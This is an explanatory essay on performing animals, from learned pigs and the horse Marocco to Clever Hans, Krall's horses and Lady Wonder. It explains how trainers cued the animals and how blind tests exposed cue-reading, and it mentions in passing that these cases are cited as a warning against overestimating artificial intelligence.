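# Learned pigs, wonder horses and the mistake of taking cue-reading for intelligence

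## The learned pigs and how they were trained, 1783 to the 1820s

A learned pig was one that a showman had trained to pick up cards in its mouth, so that it appeared to spell words, do sums and tell the time. Learned pigs drew paying crowds in Britain, Ireland and the United States from the 1780s into the 1820s. Audiences often credited them with an understanding they did not have, as they did with other performing animals, from an Elizabethan horse to the twentieth-century horses Clever Hans and Lady Wonder. Researchers now cite the best known of these cases as a warning against overestimating artificial intelligence.

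In a typical show the trainer laid a ring of lettered and numbered cards on the floor and stood inside it with the pig. Someone in the audience asked how many ladies were present, what time a gentleman's watch showed, or how to spell the questioner's name. The pig walked along the cards with its nose down, took one to the trainer, then went back for the next until the answer was complete. Boston 1775's *Pinchbeck's Pig in Salem* (2012) reprints a May 1798 notice in which the showman William Frederick Pinchbeck advertised his "Pig of Knowledge" in Salem, Massachusetts. He promised that the pig would also read handwriting, give the date, distinguish colours and answer any question in the first four rules of arithmetic. Admission was a quarter of a dollar, half price for children, with a refund if the pig disappointed.

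The pig was following its trainer's cues. A *cue* is a signal, deliberate or not, that indicates to the performer which response will earn a reward. The men who questioned Clever Hans, for example, gave cues without knowing it. *Cue-reading* is giving right answers by responding to cues, without working the answers out. It sometimes produces no wrong answers at all, so an audience cannot tell it from knowledge by waiting for mistakes.

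### Marocco and the counting horses

The trick was old by the 1780s. From the late 1580s William Bankes, a former retainer of the Earl of Essex, showed a horse named Marocco in London inn yards and later across Europe. Marocco used his hoof to tap out the number of coins in a spectator's purse and picked out people Bankes described. A Shrewsbury journal for September 1591 records that many onlookers thought this impossible without magic or a familiar spirit. According to later accounts, an official in Paris arrested Bankes for sorcery in 1601, and Bankes had to explain that he directed the horse with small hand movements.

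Horse trainers of the time taught counting with a rod. The trainer rapped the horse on the shin until it lifted a foot, gave it bread, and repeated this until the foot rose and fell with the rod. Then he made the rod's movement smaller until spectators no longer noticed it.

Rid's English conjuring manual, *The Art of Iugling or Legerdemaine* (1612), clearly describes how a counting horse then on show in London followed its master's cues. Rid did not name the horse, which may have been an imitator of Marocco, who had probably died by about 1606. The master throws three dice and asks for the number on the first. The horse paws the ground while the master stands stone still. When the count is right, the master lifts his shoulders and stirs a little, and the horse stops. If the master never stirred, Rid wrote, the horse would paw a hundred times together. The trick depended on the master knowing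 the number, as Rid noted: "nothing can be done, but his master must first know". He told readers they could see this for themselves if they watched closely. He did not suggest hiding the dice from the master, which would have shown whether the horse could count.

### Bisset, Nicholson and Toby

Samuel Bisset, a Scotsman with a travelling animal show, is the first person known to have trained a pig for such an act. According to Birkett (2017), in *The Pig on the British Stage*, he introduced the Learned Pig to Dublin in 1783. After Bisset died, a Mr Nicholson took over the pig and showed it in Nottingham in 1784 and in London in 1785, first at a house in Charing Cross and then with a circus at Sadler's Wells. The pig toured again in 1786 and 1787. Bell (2012), in *The Adams Family and the Wonderful Pig*, reports that the American diplomat Thomas Jefferson paid a shilling to see it in London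 in the spring of 1786 and left no comment on it.

By February 1788 a learned pig was at the George and Angel Inn in Stamford. In his notice in the Stamford Mercury, Nicholson claimed to have taught a turtle to fetch and carry, six turkey cocks to perform a country dance and three cats to play the dulcimer, but above all to have conquered the "natural obstinacy and stupidity" of a pig. Bisset, who had since died, had trained the famous learned pig, so Nicholson was either taking credit for Bisset's work or showing a different pig.

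There are other reasons to doubt that one animal had the whole career. One report put the pig's death in 1788, but a later one said it had just returned from revolutionary France. *When Pigs That Could Spell, Read And Count Were All The Rage* (Noble, 2025) prefers 1788 for the death but acknowledges that nobody can easily tell how many pigs there were. The showmen also had good reason to replace an animal quietly and advertise the new one under the same name.

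The name Toby belongs to a pig that the illusionist Nicholas Hoare brought to London in 1817. The Victoria and Albert Museum keeps one of the handbills, with the date 1 March 1817 added in ink, and its catalogue entry, *Toby the Sapient Pig*, gives the wording. According to the handbill, Toby would spell, read, cast accounts, play cards, tell the time by a spectator's own watch, tell anyone's age and, "what is more Astonishing", discover a person's thoughts. For a shilling the audience could also buy Toby's autobiography, a mock rags-to-riches story with a picture of the author in a sty full of books, a quill behind his ear. In it, Toby's mother eats books from a gentleman's library while pregnant with him, which explains his love of learning, and his master names him with a pun on "To be or not to be".

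Bell calls the pig of 1785 "Toby" as well. But the pig has no name in Nicholson's 1788 advertisement, and "Toby" later became a standard name for performing pigs, so Bell has most likely applied it thirty years too early. Writers also disagree about where the later Toby performed. The handbill gives the venue as the Royal Promenade Rooms, Spring Gardens. Birkett and Noble take this to mean Vauxhall Pleasure Gardens, whereas the V&A catalogue places it in a street near what is now Trafalgar Square. The street is the better guess, since indoor rooms suit the first of March better than a pleasure garden.

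Toby soon had a rival at 29 Old Bond Street called Souchanguyee, the Mysterious Pig. Its advertisements of about 1818 included a spectator's complaint that the pig at Spring Gardens had "sadly disappointed" him. Accounts differ on whether Souchanguyee was the pig or the Chinese philosopher who had supposedly taught it, and according to some, Pinchbeck owned the pig.

### Pinchbeck's lessons

None of these advertisements explains the method, but Pinchbeck, who exhibited a learned pig himself, did so in *The Expositor* (Boston, 1805), which also explained a talking temple, a magnetic swan and many card tricks. Pinchbeck was born in England into a family of clockmakers and automaton builders, and took his pig to New York in 1798. Later writers repeat as fact his claim to have shown the pig to President John Adams, but it rests on his own notices, and Bell knows of no document among the Adams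 papers that confirms it.

He wrote the book as letters to a friend, "A. B.", who buys a young pig and trains it by following his instructions. Porkopolis' *Building a Learned Pig*, an introduction to a modern reprint, describes A. B. as most likely imaginary, so the friend's success is not independent evidence that the method worked. The evidence in its favour is the detail of the account, which includes the tedious parts of the training and the ways it goes wrong.

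The trainer starts with a pig seven or eight weeks old and lets it roam the humbler part of the house until it is tame. Then, three times a day in a quiet room, he puts a card in its mouth and holds the mouth shut. The pig throws the card out "every moment". The trainer picks it up, puts it back and scolds the pig in a loud voice. When the pig holds on to the card, he gives it a bit of white bread or apple. Nobody else may feed it. Pinchbeck warned against starving the pig, because a ravenous pig will not hold a card when there is food nearby, and against beating it violently, because a frightened pig does badly at things it would otherwise do easily.

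In the second lesson, the card lies on the floor with one corner bent upwards. The trainer pushes the pig's head down to it, puts the card in its mouth and lifts head and card together. He repeats this until the pig picks up the card unaided. He also gets the pig used to hearing him sniff, for a reason Pinchbeck does not explain until the next lesson.

In the third lesson, the pig learns the secret of the trick, which is to take a card only when the trainer sniffs. The trainer lays down three cards, and the pig goes for whichever is handiest. The trainer, who has not sniffed, takes the card away with an angry word and puts it back. He then makes the pig take the next card or the one beyond, this time sniffing. After a few days of this, Pinchbeck wrote, the pig understands that it "must not take hold, until you give him the signal". The trainer can then add more cards, but no more than once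 a day. Pinchbeck never mentions what is printed on the cards, and it makes no difference to the lesson, because only the sniff determines which card is right.

In the last lesson, the pig learns to do this before an audience. Twelve cards lie in a circle, four inches apart, with pig and trainer inside. The trainer must now stand, since sitting before an audience would look odd and impolite, and the change upsets the pig, which runs about the room. A string round its neck keeps it within the circle. It learns to walk round at the length of the string with its nose to the cards, and when it hears the sniff it snatches the card in front of it. The trainer steps back at once, and the pig follows with the card and gets its bread. The string can come off after four or five days. Pinchbeck allowed at least a fortnight for the whole lesson and advised patience with "many mistakes".

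### Why one signal is enough

In Pinchbeck's arrangement, a pig that knows only one signal can perform many tricks. The pig walks past every card, and the trainer gives the signal when it reaches the right one. If he instead had to tell the pig "fetch M", he would need a separate signal for every letter, and the pig would have to learn all of them.

In a hypothetical example, 26 letter cards lie in alphabetical order, and the trainer replaces each card after use and starts the pig from A each time. Asked to spell the name MARY, the pig passes twelve cards without hearing anything, hears a sniff at the thirteenth and picks up M. The sniff comes at the first card on the second round, the eighteenth on the third and the twenty-fifth on the fourth. Over the four rounds, the pig comes to a card 57 times. It hears nothing and walks on 53 times, and it hears a sniff and picks up the card four times.

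The number of four-letter strings that the pig could have produced is

26 × 26 × 26 × 26 = 456,976.

A pig choosing letters at random would very rarely spell MARY, so spectators were right to conclude that the pig had not just been lucky. Their mistake was to conclude that it could spell. A correct spelling is just as likely if the trainer knows the letters and the pig has only learned to respond to the trainer's sniff. Harder questions don't help to distinguish these explanations, because a longer word requires more sniffs but no more knowledge from the pig.

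The many accomplishments listed on the handbills thus reduce to fetching cards on cue. To give the time as 7.25, the pig fetches a 7, a 2 and a 5 after the trainer reads the watch. To multiply six by seven, it fetches a 4 and a 2 after the trainer does the sum. A placard in Thomas Rowlandson's 1785 cartoon jokingly describes the pig as well versed in all languages, but a trainer who could spell in Latin could soon have taught a pig to fetch the letters of Latin words on cue.

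The trainer has to know the answer, as Rid had seen, so some feats took extra work. In Salem, Pinchbeck invited spectators to draw a card from a pack and hide it, and the pig then identified it. Pinchbeck explained that he had arranged the pack beforehand in an order he remembered by the sentence "Eight Kings tried to save nine fine Ladies for one sick Jack", which gives the sequence eight, king, three, ten, two, seven, nine, five, queen, four, ace, six, jack. The suits alternated in a fixed pattern. When a spectator drew a card, Pinchbeck slipped the cards that had lain above it to the bottom of the pack and glanced at the bottom one. If that was the eight of clubs, the missing card was the king of hearts. He then had the pig fetch the matching card from the floor in the same way as in spelling.

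Pinchbeck could vouch only for his own pigs, but we can infer fairly safely that Nicholson's and Hoare's worked in the same way. The feats they advertised were almost identical to his, including the one with a spectator's watch, and a trainer could have directed all of them with one signal.

### What the spectators believed

Some people took the pig as evidence that animals reason. In a children's book of the 1780s by Sarah Trimmer, a lady says she had long thought of animals as mere machines, but that seeing the Learned Pig has "deranged these ideas". Others suspected from the start that the pig was being prompted. Birkett describes a manuscript plan for *Omai*, a Covent Garden pantomime of 1785, in which a family consults the pig and marvels at its answers while the audience can see the owner pinching its tail. When the family gets up to leave without paying, the pig notices and alerts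 its master. The scene may never have been performed, but whoever planned it expected a London audience to enjoy both the exposure of the trick and the suggestion that the pig was clever after all.

Pinchbeck is the source for the more lurid beliefs about the pig. In the first letter of his book, A. B. reports that some people attribute the pig's performance to witchcraft, and that others think the spirit of "the grunting philosopher" once animated a man. At an inn, A. B. hears a grave old gentleman declare that the pig ought to be burnt and its master banished. Somebody may have said so, but Pinchbeck announced in his preface that he was writing to cure the public of superstition, which gave him a reason to portray the public as superstitious. The reborn soul was also an old joke by then. An anonymous "officer of the Royal Navy" had published a comic life of the London pig in which its soul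 passes through many earlier bodies, including that of a man who held horses outside a playhouse and wrote five of Shakespeare's plays. Witchcraft is more believable as a sincere opinion, given what people in Shrewsbury had thought of Marocco, but the only evidence that anyone believed it of the pig comes from Pinchbeck, who was a showman.

Samuel Johnson made the most famous comment on the pig, though he never saw the act. The poet Anna Seward had seen it at Nottingham and told him about it on one of her last visits. The University of Pennsylvania's *the learned pig* quotes her from James Boswell's *Life of Johnson* as saying that the pig did "all that we have observed exhibited by dogs and horses". Johnson answered that pigs were a race unjustly slandered. "Pig has, it seems, not been wanting to man, but man to pig", he said, since people allow no time for a pig's education and kill it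 at a year old. Another guest supposed that the training must have involved great torture. Johnson agreed and asked the pig's age. Told that it was three, he said it had no cause to complain, because without an education it would have been killed two years earlier.

Johnson was right that a pig can be taught, but he did not ask what this one had been taught.

### What the pig learned

By the end of Pinchbeck's course, a pig could hold a card without dropping it, lift one from the floor, walk in a circle in front of strangers, and leave a dozen cards alone until it heard a faint sound from one particular person. This took considerable attention and restraint for an animal that had begun by spitting the card out every few seconds. The pig had learned nothing about letters, because no step of the training taught them.

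The pig may also have learned something nobody had set out to teach. Once A. B. reports that his pig is fully trained, Pinchbeck tells him that he can gradually give up the sniff, because the pig "will appear to read your thoughts". The trainer's position will be enough, by which Pinchbeck means the stance that "will naturally arise from your anxiety", not an agreed spot or a set gesture. A. B. tries this and it works. Pinchbeck admits that it amazed him as much as any spectator and persuaded him that pigs have more instinct than dogs or horses.

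Pinchbeck's later explanation, in the appendix to the book, is more deliberate. A. B. advises him that a fuller account of how the pig manages without the signal would increase sales, so he gives one. The trainer steps to the side of the circle opposite the card he wants, and the pig, which dislikes going in a direct line, fetches it. The trainer steps back as soon as the pig has the right card in its mouth. If the pig takes a card too far to the right, he stays where he is and leans a little to the right, and the pig drops that card and takes the one he intends. The general rule is that the trainer moves in the opposite direction to the one the pig should take.

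The two accounts do not fully agree, since the trainer gives the card away involuntarily in the first and steers the pig deliberately in the second. Both could be true of the same man on different evenings, and the training makes either plausible. For weeks, the trainer had sniffed while watching a particular card and waiting for the pig to reach it, then stepped back when the pig got it right. His posture accompanied the bread as regularly as the sniff did, so a pig that noticed this could follow his posture without needing the sound.

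## Clever Hans and the test that found the signal, 1904 to 1911

Unlike Pinchbeck, who knew that his pig was waiting for a sniff, Wilhelm von Osten did not know that his horse Hans was waiting for a signal from him. Von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, believed that Hans could think and took no money for showing him. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and they did not know they were signalling either.

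The fullest account is *Clever Hans (The Horse of Mr. Von Osten)* (1911) by Oskar Pfungst, the psychologist who worked out what the signal was. Around noon each day, visitors gathered in a paved courtyard in the north of the city, where von Osten stood beside Hans with a supply of bread and carrots. Hans tapped out numbers with his right forefoot, nodded for yes and shook his head for no. When someone asked him to add two fifths and a half, he tapped 9 and then 10. He spelled by tapping two numbers for each letter, one for its row on a chart and one for its place in that row. Experienced teachers put him at the level of a child of 13 or 14.

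Von Osten had taught Hans for four years, much as he would have taught a child. He set up one wooden pin, said "Raise the foot! One!" and guided the hoof by hand until Hans tapped once. Then he moved on to two pins, then three. For addition, he hid some of the pins behind a cloth, let Hans tap the number still showing, and said an emphatic "and" as he lifted the cloth. He rewarded every right answer with bread or carrots.

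### The commission of September 1904

In July 1904 the zoologist and African traveller Carl Georg Schillings came to the courtyard as a sceptic. Hans answered him correctly, and Schillings was soon bringing new guests every day. This made fraud less likely, though some of the public concluded that Schillings was in on it. Carl Stumpf, the director of the Psychological Institute at the University of Berlin, called for an investigation, and thirteen people met on 11 and 12 September. They included the circus manager Paul Busch, the director of the Berlin zoo, a vet, teachers and retired army officers. They wanted to find out whether anyone was using tricks, meaning intentional signals.

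One member watched von Osten's head, another his eyes, and others his hands. Busch, who knew how circus trainers signal, watched his whole body. Hans got everything right, and nobody saw a signal. Busch then asked for a session with no other member present, and again saw no signal.

The commission reported that there were no tricks, and that unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar" were not involved. Both statements were correct, since von Osten was almost certainly not signalling on purpose and Hans was not relying on any movement that Busch knew. Many people took the report to mean that Hans could think, but the commission had not said so and had left open the possibility of a signal that nobody had yet noticed. Stumpf suspected an involuntary whisper through the nose. He later admitted that he could not believe a horse would see movements that escaped Busch.

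Failing to find a signal does not prove that there isn't one. The commission came close to a better method on its second day. Schillings gave Hans a number while von Osten was indoors, then left. Von Osten, who did not know the number, came back and asked Hans for a sum starting from it. In five trials Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. Pfungst later suggested that some onlookers had remembered the number and that Hans had picked it up from one of them.

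### When the questioner did not know the answer

In a *blind test*, nobody the performer can perceive knows the right answer. Experimenters can use it without knowing what the signal might be. In such a test, Hans's accuracy should stay the same if he worked out the answers himself, but fall to chance if he relied on cues from people who knew them.

Stumpf's small team worked with Hans about four times a week from 13 October to 29 November 1904, mostly in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. Pfungst made friends with the horse, then ran the experiments and asked most of the questions. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which the questioner did not, so that nobody could blame the failures on a tired horse or a bad day.

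For the reading test, an experimenter held up number cards so that only Hans could see them. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. These are the results that Pfungst gives in *Clever Hans* for four of the tasks:

| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
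| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a given word in a row of placards | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

In total, Hans gave about 7 right answers in 100 trials when the questioner did not know the answer, and 92 in 95 when he did. Von Osten got no better results than the other questioners. In one of his runs, Hans tapped 14 for a card marked 8 that von Osten could not see, then tapped 8 once von Osten had seen it.

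Pfungst attributed the few successes to chance, helped by the horse's habit of tapping three when in doubt. But when Hans named the right day of the week for 4 dates out of 14 without the questioner knowing the answers, the cause was the horse's keeper, who happened to be standing there and knew those four. Keeping the answer from the questioner is therefore not enough if the animal is also watching somebody who knows it.

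### When the horse could not see the questioner

Pfungst next wanted to know which sense Hans was using. He fitted the horse with large blinders, 15 centimetres square, and had the questioner stand where Hans could hear but not see him. Hans tore at his lines to look at the man, so Pfungst sorted the 102 trials by whether Hans had seen him. Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials (6%) in which he certainly had not seen the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he had. In the other 11, where Pfungst could not tell, Hans was right 18% of the time. Hans wore the blinders in every trial, so discomfort cannot explain the difference.

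An earlier attempt at this test went wrong because the blinders von Osten supplied were too small. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round them. Hans was right in 72% of those trials, but in only 24% of the 25 trials in which he definitely could not see. Von Osten counted both groups as trials without sight, so Hans appeared to get more than half of his answers right without seeing the questioner. The same doubt applies to any barrier that an animal may be able to see past, including the screens that the American researchers Joseph and Louisa Rhine later used with Lady Wonder.

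### The bend and the jerk

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Schillings and the other successful questioners made the same movements. Pfungst then realised he had been making them himself. He later estimated that von Osten's head moved up no more than a fifth of a millimetre, though the broad brim of von Osten's hat enlarged the movement by about half.

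To check that the jerk came before the horse's reaction, one observer timed the questioner with a stopwatch while another timed Hans. When Pfungst was the questioner, the jerk came first in 92 to 100% of trials, depending on the observer. When von Osten was the questioner, the three observers recorded the jerk first in only 48, 60 and 88% of trials, even in the second, more practised series. Pfungst blamed the small size of the movement, which is plausible, but these timings would not have convinced a determined critic.

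Pfungst got far better evidence by making the movements on purpose. When he stood upright, Hans did nothing, whatever Pfungst said. When he lowered his head a little, Hans began to tap in 29 trials out of 30, with or without a question. Hans even began tapping when Pfungst stooped to write a note. Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20 taps, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the 14th tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this kind gave similar results. They contradict some later writers, who say that Pfungst never tried to produce wrong answers in this way.

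The signal also explained habits that admirers had taken for signs of intelligence. Questioners leaned further forward for large numbers, and the further they leaned, the faster Hans tapped. Admirers had thought he was hurrying to finish a long job. Hans also sometimes seemed to catch himself about to add one tap too many. This happened when the questioner jerked his head up slightly late.

Hans's mistakes followed the same pattern. He also fetched cloths of a given colour from a row, guided by the direction von Osten was facing. Of the 63 errors he made with von Osten, 73% were to the cloth next to the right one, whatever its colour. Hans responded to sound in this task as well. If von Osten called out as the horse was about to pick up the wrong cloth, it moved on to the next.

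### Pfungst plays the horse

From November 1904, Pfungst played the horse's role in laboratory experiments. A volunteer stood on his right and concentrated on a number, and Pfungst tapped with his hand until he saw what he took to be the signal to stop. He tried this with 25 people, including children of five and six, and all but two made the same small jerk of the head without knowing it. The two exceptions were scientists who, according to Pfungst, always thought in the most abstract way. One of them had also failed to get any answer from Hans.

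In a second series, twelve volunteers thought of words such as "up", "down", "left", "right", "yes" and "no", choosing from four or six at a time. Pfungst guessed the word from their head and eye movements. He was right in 73% of 350 trials, while blind guessing would have given at most about 25%. He also attached levers to volunteers' heads and recorded the movements on a revolving drum. The head jerk averaged one millimetre, and he reacted to it in about three tenths of a second, the same reaction time he estimated for Hans.

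Volunteers who knew what Pfungst was looking for became harder to read. His success with one of them, a student named von Manteuffel, fell from 73% to 20% as the man grew self-conscious. A questioner who suspects that he is giving signals may therefore stop, but he can't rely on doing so. Pfungst himself still jerked his head whenever he concentrated on a number, long after he had discovered the movement. When he asked Hans how many angles a hexagon has, the horse answered 6, then 2, then 27, each time giving the number Pfungst was thinking of.

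The performer can also shape the signals he receives. Pfungst asked people to think of one of four words, *Ibis*, *Irbis*, *Kiebitz* and *Kürbis*, and answered each word with an arm movement he had chosen. After a few rounds, two of his volunteers were making small head movements in the matching directions, and he named their words in 35 trials without an error. They thought his arm movements were irrelevant. Something similar probably happened in the courtyard, where Schillings and Pfungst had both picked up the head turn that made Hans shake his head for "no".

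### Why Pfungst needed both results

The blind test showed that Hans got his answers from people, but it did not show how. Members of the public had already proposed thought-waves, hypnosis and rays from the brain. Von Osten's explanation still assumed that Hans was intelligent. He thought the horse could tell when a questioner did not know the answer, and that it then lost respect for him and played pranks. This explanation fits every figure in the table, but it is much harder to reconcile with Hans tapping 20 when the questioner had asked for 13, because that questioner knew the answer.

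Without the blind test, the questioner's head movement would not have been enough to show that Hans relied on cues either. A questioner who is counting along might jerk his head because the horse has reached the right number, so a horse that really could count would also see many jerks, and might learn to obey them. The blind test showed that Hans could not answer correctly without them.

Psychologists now speak of a *Clever Hans effect* when unintended cues produce right answers and people mistake those answers for evidence of the ability they are testing. Pinchbeck's pig is not an example, because Pinchbeck signalled on purpose.

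### Von Osten's reaction

When the first trials with blinders failed, von Osten was astonished and flew into what Stumpf called a "tragi-comic rage" at the horse. The next day he believed in Hans as firmly as ever. After Stumpf told him the results, he wrote to forbid further experiments, saying that their purpose had been to confirm his theories. The University of Wuppertal's *The thinking horse from Elberfeld* describes him as withdrawing, deeply frustrated. According to Stumpf, however, he kept exhibiting Hans, and visitors kept saying they could see no signal.

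Pfungst thought it very unlikely that von Osten was a fraud. Before Schillings appeared, von Osten had offered to let strangers examine the horse, and he could not have known that they would make the same movements as he did. Pfungst attributed von Osten's mistake to his habits as a schoolmaster. Von Osten never set a harder problem until Hans had mastered the easier ones. If he had asked out of turn for the logarithm of 1000, Hans would presumably have tapped 3 at once, which might have made him suspicious.

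### Krall's horses

Von Osten died in 1909, and Hans passed to Karl Krall, a wealthy jeweller from Elberfeld who had never accepted Pfungst's explanation. *The Elberfeld Horses* (Vezzani, 2013) describes how Krall taught more horses by von Osten's methods. By Krall's account, one of them, Muhamed, could add and subtract after thirteen days and multiply and divide after twenty, and was soon extracting roots. Krall's 1912 book impressed some eminent people, including the biologist Ernst Haeckel and the psychologist Édouard Claparède, but twenty-four scientists signed a protest against his theory at a zoological congress in 1913.

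The critics wanted a blind test. Krall turned down all three of Pfungst's requests to study the horses, and admitted in his book that his own few attempts at such tests had largely failed. Claparède did get to work with the horses in Krall's absence in March 1913, but they got almost every answer wrong, whether or not he knew it himself. Krall said the horses had not liked Claparède. The result was inconclusive because a blind test is only informative if the animal does well in the ordinary trials alongside it.

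His supporters had two better arguments. The first was that the horses sometimes performed when no one in the stable knew the answer. The writer Maurice Maeterlinck reported that, alone with the horses, he drew three cards without looking at them and got the correct sum from each. The second was that one of the horses, Berto, was blind, so he could not have been watching anybody's head.

A Danish conjurer who performed as Faustinus studied the horses in 1913 and gave the most convincing reply. He began to suspect Albert, the groom, when Albert immediately spotted a mistake Faustinus had planted in a fourth-root problem. Faustinus then found that Muhamed answered correctly only when he could perceive Albert, who could signal even from far outside the stable. Muhamed stopped tapping when Albert slightly shook his head. Knowing this, Faustinus could get right or wrong answers from Muhamed at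 will. This would also explain Maeterlinck's result, but only if Albert could see the cards too.

Albert did not need to be a mathematician, because there were easy methods for finding several kinds of root, as Faustinus pointed out. For example, if the cube root of 274,625 is known to be a whole number, it must end in 5, because only numbers ending in 5 have cubes ending in 5. Removing the last three digits of 274,625 leaves 274, which lies between 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 and 7 × 7 × 7 = 343, so the root begins with 6 and must be 65. With practice, a groom could do this in seconds.

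Berto was blind, but he could still hear and feel. Faustinus found that Berto too failed when he could not perceive the groom, Albert, but he never discovered the signal because Krall stopped the investigation. The case against Berto is therefore less complete than the case against Hans or Muhamed, though it is still strong evidence that he could not calculate. Krall's side attacked Faustinus as a mere conjurer and fortune-teller. The psychologist Friedrich Schumann replied that such a man was better suited than scholars to catching a groom giving signals.

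Krall never gave up, and came to think that his horses could not only reason but also communicate by telepathy. *Clever Hans and his effects* (De Sio and Marazia, 2014) treats the horses as a neglected chapter in the history of experimental parapsychology.

### Animals that did better

Stumpf and Pfungst drew different lessons from Hans. Stumpf thought that if four years of patient teaching had produced no trace of conceptual thought, this supported the old view that horses and animals below them are incapable of it. Pfungst was more cautious. He wrote that Hans had led a dull life in a stall and that one horse's failure should not decide the question for animals in general. His caution was justified, because a control that exposes cue-reading in one animal can confirm a real ability in another.

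The owners of Rico, a border collie, said he knew the names of about 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski, Josep Call and Julia Fischer tested this in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (2004) by laying out ten of the objects in one room while Rico waited with his owner in another. The owner then asked for two of them, one after the other. Rico could not see anyone while he was choosing, so he had only the word to go on. Hans had failed as soon as he lost sight of his questioner, but Rico brought the right object 37 times out of 40. A dog choosing at random would have been right about four times.

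Pigs can also learn more than when to pick up a card. In *Acquisition of a Joystick-Operated Video Task by Pigs (Sus scrofa)*, Croney and Boysen (2021) trained four pigs to move a cursor on a screen by pushing a joystick with their snouts. In the hardest version that Croney and Boysen analysed, the pig had to hit a target on one of the four sides of the screen. A pig moving the cursor at random would hit it with its first movement 25% of the time. In their last 50 trials, Ivory scored 76%, Hamlet 48%, Omelet 42% and Ebony 34%.

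Croney and Boysen count all four scores as better than chance. Ebony's score is weak evidence, because a pig guessing at random would do at least as well in about one in ten blocks of 50 trials. The other three scores are hard to explain by luck. None of the pigs met the standard researchers had set for monkeys and chimpanzees, perhaps partly because the pigs were long-sighted and had to steer with their snouts.

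A computer placed each target at random and recorded the result, so a hopeful experimenter could not miscount in the pigs' favour. But an experimenter stood beside the pen to praise and touch the pigs after each success, and may have been able to see the screen. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than Rico's, and it would be worth repeating with the experimenter out of the pigs' sight and hearing.

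## Lady Wonder and the scientists who concluded telepathy, 1927 to 1957

In 1929 two American researchers, Joseph Banks Rhine and his wife Louisa, concluded that a mare in Richmond, Virginia, could not reason or even read, and must be getting her answers by telepathy, the direct passage of thoughts from one mind to another. This was a narrower conclusion than Krall's.

Claudia Fonda bought the mare as a two-week-old foal in 1924 or 1925, named her Lady and raised her on a bottle. Fonda told LIFE magazine that the horse would come when Fonda was merely thinking of calling her. She taught Lady to spell with children's lettered blocks, and by 1927 Lady was well known for spelling, arithmetic and mind-reading. Lady later outgrew the blocks and used a piano-sized device with two rows of keys. When she pressed a key with her nose, a tin card with a letter or number on it popped up.

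Visitors paid a dollar for three questions. Waters (2012), in *Lady Wonder, the Talking Horse*, reports more than 150,000 paying customers over the years. According to Weird Historian's *Lady Wonder*, the city council voted to class Lady as an educated horse rather than a fortune teller, which saved Fonda a yearly fee of $1,000. Unlike von Osten, Fonda had a business to protect. She also had some experience as a trainer, having taught tricks to a Shetland pony, and her Pomeranian played the piano for visitors.

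Fonda rearranged the letters before each session. This doesn't make the task harder for a horse that is waiting for a signal, as long as the person giving the signal can see the letters.

Some of Lady's feats were more puzzling. In the late 1920s a journalist watched her give the date on a coin that only its owner had seen. Another visitor set a clock to 6.10 and held its face against her body, and she answered 6, 1, 0. *Lady, the Wonder Horse* (2016) quotes a Dr Gayle, who studied her in 1927 and was convinced there was no conscious trickery, but did not accept mind-reading either. "What's the solution of the puzzle? I don't know!" he told the Richmond Times-Dispatch.

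### The Rhines' first visit

In the winter of 1927–28 the Rhines and the Duke University psychologist William McDougall spent about a week testing Lady, using a tent they put up outside her stable. The Rhines were not especially credulous. They had already accused a popular Boston medium, Mina Crandon, of fraud, which annoyed some fellow researchers, according to the Psi Encyclopedia, a reference work on psychical research.

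They published their results in the Journal of Abnormal and Social Psychology in 1929 as *An Investigation of a "Mind-Reading" Horse*. They found no sign of superior intelligence. Lady did not recognise the letters she was spelling with, and she could answer correctly only if someone present knew the answer. This contradicted Fonda, who said any horse could do the same if its owner taught it the alphabet.

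The Rhines then looked for signals from Fonda. They restricted what she could say, how she could move and whether she could see the horse. They reported that Lady kept answering correctly, even when Fonda did not know the answer. In one test, J. B. Rhine wrote "Mesopotamia", "Hindustan" and "Carolina" on paper and kept the words hidden, and Lady spelled out all three.

The Rhines' best evidence came from the trials in which Fonda did not know the answer. Sceptics suspected her of directing the horse, but she could not have directed it to an answer she did not know. Luck does not explain the results either, since the three words have 28 letters in total.

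How much these trials prove depends on how many there were and how often Lady was right, and most later accounts leave this out. Weird Historian reports, without giving a source, that there were about 500 tests in all, and that Lady was right in 4 of 11 when she wore a blindfold and in none of 5 when Fonda did not know the answer. The last figure contradicts the Rhines' own summary, so it may cover only some of the trials, or it may be wrong. Duke University Libraries' *Early Studies in Parapsychology at Duke* notes that the original reports and data are still in the university's archive, so a historian could settle the question.

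If the figures are right, the five failures matter more than their small number suggests. A horse that was normally right nine times in ten would miss all five only once in 100,000 such tests, whereas one guessing among ten digits would do so about 59% of the time. The blindfold result is harder to interpret, because a horse guessing among ten blocks would get 4 or more right out of 11 in only about one test in 50. Lady may still have been getting some help, possibly from sounds, which a blindfold does not block.

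Weird Historian also reports that Lady gave the cube root of 27 but failed to give the cube root of 1,728, which is 12. Rhine presumably knew both answers, and a horse reading his mind should have found both equally easy. If Lady was relying on Fonda, she would have failed whenever the arithmetic was too hard for Fonda.

### Telepathy by elimination

"There is left only the telepathic explanation", the Rhines wrote, by which they meant a mental influence that travelled "by an unknown process". Their argument had four steps:

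1. Lady was right too often for luck to be the explanation.
2. She did not work out the answers herself, so she got them from somebody who knew them.
3. The controls ruled out every ordinary way of getting them.
4. She therefore got them by telepathy.

The Rhines had good evidence that Lady was not just lucky and that she depended on other people, but much less reason to think they had ruled out every ordinary kind of cue. They had ruled out the cues they could think of, and had looked for them mainly in Fonda. When Fonda did not know the answer, somebody else present did. That person could have been cueing Lady without knowing it, as Pfungst had cued Hans, so the Rhines needed to control their own movements as carefully as Fonda's.

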